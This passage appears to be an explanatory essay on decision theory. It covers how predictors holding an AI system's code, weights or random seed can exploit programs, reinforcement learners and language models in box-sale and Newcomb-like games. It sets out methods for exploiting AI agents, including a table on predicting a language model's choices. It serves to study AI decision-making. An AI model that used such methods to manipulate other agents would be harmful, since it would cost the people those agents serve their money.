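A causal decision theorist will buy a box whatever he thinks of the seller's accuracy, so she doesn't have to show him any of this evidence. But he will pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid the $3 offer only if he estimates her accuracy at above 0.733. If he wanted her record to distinguish 0.75 from 0.733 by two standard errors, she would have to show him about 2,700 predictions.

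## Programs and learning systems as the predicted party

The best of the measured records against people was 61.7% accuracy, but a predictor can do far better against a program by running it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller knows its source code, she can predict its choice perfectly, however it reasons. Topper explains in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) that a deterministic decision procedure always gives the same output for the same input.

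An accuracy of 1 exceeds all the thresholds for box sales. The seller never pays out a prize, so she keeps the whole price and can offer as large a prize as she likes. If she sells $1 boxes with a $1,000 prize, a program that follows CDT values at least one of them at $500 or more, but the box it buys is empty. On Monday, the program would pay any fee below a dollar to avoid the sale. In Newcomb's problem, perfect prediction makes one-boxers richer than two-boxers whenever the large sum exceeds the small one.

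Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a repeated game run by a predictor who has the agent's source code. The stakes are the same as in the game where a player writes down zero or one. An agent that follows CDT again keeps playing and loses a dollar every round. Casper argues that even a system more capable than any human could have such a weakness, because the weakness would seldom matter in ordinary situations.

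To predict perfectly, the seller also has to know everything the program will read before it chooses. Neal notes that engineers design digital computers so that their state can be copied. A predictor could run a copy of the program in the same artificial environment on a faster computer, and would know the choice before the original began to deliberate. Giving the program live video from the outside world would prevent this. So would giving it random numbers, unless the predictor knew the *seed*, the starting value from which a computer generates a sequence that only looks random.

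A predictor with a copy of the program can also find out what the program would do in situations that never arise. In an example from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment simulates how the agent would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. It then gives the agent a reward of 1 if its real action matches the simulated one and −1 otherwise. A box seller could likewise try many prices and prizes on a copy before making a real offer.

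A program that knows its own code may still be unable to work out which box it will buy in time to buy the other. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical code, in which an agent can find out what the code does only by making its decision. A buyer in that position can know that the seller is always right without knowing which box she left empty. MacDermott and his co-authors expect AI systems to meet such predictors more often than people do, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training).

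### A buyer who may be the simulation

A predictor who runs a copy brings back Neal's exception to two-boxing, in which the chooser may herself be the simulation. Let w be the probability she gives to that. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Provided that she cares about the real person's money, CDT recommends one box when

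1,000,000w − 1,000(1 − w) > 0

which means that w must exceed 1/1001. Neal himself sets w at one half, since there is one real chooser and one simulated one, and one-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the calculation, because each difference is the same whatever the other chooser does.

A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from either choice, so the chooser would decide as if she were real and take both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulated person not to care about the real one, since the two would be nearly identical. He is less sure about AI systems, and says the right choice for an AI may differ from the right one for a human. It's unclear, for example, whether two computers running the same program in the same environment produce two conscious beings or one.

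The idea has already reached box sales. The variant described earlier, in which the seller fills the boxes according to what a simulated buyer does, comes from a 2024 essay on whether CDT can justify the best advance policy by changing how it handles uncertainty about who one is. Neal's method can also be applied to the original Adversarial Offer, with price c and prize v. Suppose the buyer gives a probability x to his counterpart buying B1. If he is real, buying B1 gains him (1 − x)v − c. If he is the simulation, buying B1 causes the seller to leave it empty, which costs the real buyer v if he buys it too. CDT therefore prefers buying B1 to declining when

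(1 − w)(v − c) > xv

His probabilities for the two boxes add up to at most 1, so x is at most one half for one of them. The seller is certain of a sale if w is below one half and

v > 2c(1 − w)/(1 − 2w)

| Buyer's probability of being the simulation | Prize that guarantees a sale, at a price of $1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | over $2.00 |
| 0.1 | over $2.25 |
| 0.25 | over $3.00 |
| 0.4 | over $6.00 |
| 0.5 | none |

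A 1/1001 probability of being the simulation changes the recommendation in Newcomb's problem but hardly affects the sale. This is because a simulated one-boxer earns the real chooser a million dollars whatever the real chooser does, while a simulated buyer who declines helps only if the real buyer accepts. A seller who predicts perfectly can also raise the prize at no cost, so she can guarantee a sale to any buyer whose w is below one half.

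At one half, no prize guarantees a sale, but the buyer may still buy. If he is sure that his counterpart will decline, x is zero for both boxes, and either one looks worth buying at any prize above the price. His counterpart reasons the same way, so both buy the same box and the real buyer finds it empty. The seller may also be able to predict a simple program by reading its code. If she sees that it settles ties alphabetically, she may not have to run it, and then the buyer could not be a simulation.

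### Learning from what each purchase returned

A system that learns from rewards may simply record what each action has returned and repeat whatever has done best, without calculating as CDT does. MacDermott and his co-authors explain how EDT and CDT differ in the data they need. EDT needs only observations of what similar agents chose and received. CDT requires an experiment in which an outsider assigns the choices at random and the predictor can't foresee the assignments. In the box sale, purchases would lose 25 cents on average in the observational data but gain 50 cents or more in an experiment, because the seller could not predict a randomly assigned purchase.

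A learner's own purchases give it the first kind of data, as long as it makes them predictably. With the original sums, detecting a loss would take about 108 purchases and cost about $27, but the learner doesn't need statistical confidence to stop. Suppose it tries each box once and then, apart from occasional experiments, buys a box only if that box's average return so far is above zero. Each purchase loses at most a dollar, so its total loss on a box can never exceed $1 plus $1 for each experiment, however accurate the seller is.

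The experiments matter if the seller can predict them too. Take 1,000 rounds with a perfect predictor, a $1 price and a $3 prize. The learner tries each box once and then experiments with a purchase in 1% of rounds:

| Buyer | Result after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Program that computes CDT | −$1,000 |
| Learner, if the seller knows its random seed | about −$12 |
| Learner, if she knows only its usual choice | close to $0 |

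In the last row, the learner gains $2 from each experiment because the seller expected it to decline and filled both boxes. The gain makes the box it bought look good again, so the learner buys that box about twice more, finds it empty, and goes back to declining.

In 2023, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer proposed bounded inductive rationality, a standard for learners with limited computing power. Roughly, an agent must keep testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently and follow those that deliver the rewards they promise. A hypothesis that promised 50 cents from a box but repeatedly led to a loss would fail the agent's tests.

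Simple learners have also reached the evidential answer in simulations. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested unmodified learning algorithms on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In both, the algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility, according to the paper because they maximise the reward they accumulate.

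What a system learns also depends on who rewards it. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it, where the score is the expected value of each action. The agent's behaviour then depends on two decision theories, its own and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected value. In the box sale, an overseer who used CDT to score each purchase before anyone opened the box would reward buying, and the score would never reflect the money lost. A learner trained on such scores could keep buying indefinitely.

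Learners can also differ in what they count as a cause. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* (2022) presents a scheme that leads some causal decision theorists to choose suboptimally in a *bandit problem*, where an agent chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. The scheme works against agents that follow "temporal CDT", which takes causes to be physical processes ordered in time. Agents that follow the paper's alternative, structural CDT, avoid the trap because it defines causation by what constrains the sources of variation in a system. This suggests that some of CDT's losses depend on the account of causation used. The trapped agent may only have missed a gain, though, which is not a voluntary loss.

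### Predictors that respond to a policy

The learner in the table did better when the seller could foresee only its usual choice, but in Newcomb's problem the same kind of predictor makes a learner do worse. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study predictors that know a learner's *policy*, meaning the probability with which it takes each action, but not which action it will randomly pick. They consider this realistic for AI systems, which can generate numbers that look random even to someone who knows their code.

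In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing therefore averages 10p and two-boxing averages 5 + 10p.

| Probability of taking one box | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
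| 0.99 | 9.90 | 14.90 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 7.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 5.05 |

A learner that nearly always takes one box earns 5 more, on average, in the rare rounds when it takes both. It therefore shifts towards two-boxing, and the predictor responds by filling the box less often. The average payoff from each choice falls, but two-boxing still pays 5 more. If the learner's behaviour converges, it ends up taking both boxes and earning 5 a round, although always taking one box would have earned it 10.

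Bell and colleagues prove a result about learners that assign values to actions. If such a learner ends up choosing the actions it values most, and its values become accurate when its policy settles, then it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all the best available to a learner following that policy. This is a form of ratifiability, and one-boxing fails it here. A learner that stopped experimenting early enough could still settle on one-boxing, because it would never find out that two-boxing paid more.

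Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning if the predictor instead predicts each action with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise unpredictably. The average return from each action then doesn't depend on the learner's policy. A learner that estimated these averages well would take one box whenever the accuracy exceeded the usual threshold, which is 0.75 for payoffs of 5 and 10.

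In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action it rates highest, apart from occasional experiments, can't converge because it never gives the two cities equal probability. It also can't converge in the Adversarial Offer, where no definite choice is ratifiable, if the seller predicts by sampling from the learner's policy.

A learner can do better if it only somewhat favors the actions that look best. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a version of Death in Damascus in which going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which averages about 6.7. In 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds at each of many settings, the learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. In the box sale, a learner that settled on buying each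 box half the time would do as well as a coin-tosser.

Slow adjustment doesn't always work. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent throws each move as often as the learner does, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −10 for a loss. In experiments, the learners kept switching between moves. For those that usually chose the move they rated highest and only occasionally tried another, the swings became longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that neither these learners nor the others can settle down in this game.

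An agent that assigns values to whole policies avoids the mistake in Newcomb's problem. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, test one with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The predictor's accuracy α is between 0.5 and 1, and he fills the box with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

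where p is again the probability that the agent takes one box. The agent's average payoff is ten times this probability plus 1 − p dollars, so raising p increases it when 10(2α − 1) exceeds 1, or when α exceeds 0.55. This is the same threshold that 1/2 + S/(2L) gives. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each accuracy, the agent took both boxes below 0.55 and one box above it.

That agent didn't learn the threshold, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the accuracy. Their method judges each policy by the worst hypothesis the agent considers plausible, but this caution has no effect when the agent already knows everything relevant. The agent takes one box because it compares policies, and the prediction changes with the policy. Bell and colleagues' learners compare actions while treating their current policy as given, so they lose 5 a round to a predictor who reads policies perfectly.

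### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A seller who has the model's weights, its full input and its random seed can reproduce its choice exactly. If she lacks the seed, she can still run the model several times and predict whichever box it buys most often. Suppose a model always buys a box, and buys B1 60% of the time:

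| How the seller predicts | Accuracy | Largest prize before she loses, at a price of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| One run with a different seed | 0.52 | $2.08 |
| Majority of three runs | 0.53 | $2.13 |
| Majority of 101 runs | 0.596 | $2.48 |
| One run with the same seed | 1 | No limit |

More runs bring her accuracy closer to 0.6, but without the seed she can't exceed it. The model is much easier to exploit if its choices are more consistent. If it buys B1 95% of the time, she can predict its choice with an accuracy of 0.905 from a single run with a different seed.

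Whether a model would buy is a separate question. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and used it to test models from several companies. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists would accept, while others asked for verdicts on which they disagree. Models that scored better on the uncontroversial questions tended to lean further towards EDT on the disputed ones. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

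The answers are also only statements about what one should do. Models learn from text that includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem, and a model that can repeat the argument for declining might still buy a box when the same offer appears in an unfamiliar form. To measure losses, an experimenter would have to give a model money, predict its purchases by running a copy, and count how much it had left.

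Varying the accuracy stated to the model would help show how it chooses. With a $1 price and a $3 prize, a model that follows EDT should buy when the stated accuracy is below two thirds and decline when it is above, while a model that follows CDT should buy at every accuracy. If a model declined at every accuracy, the experimenter couldn't tell whether it declined because of the expected loss or because it would decline any sealed box.
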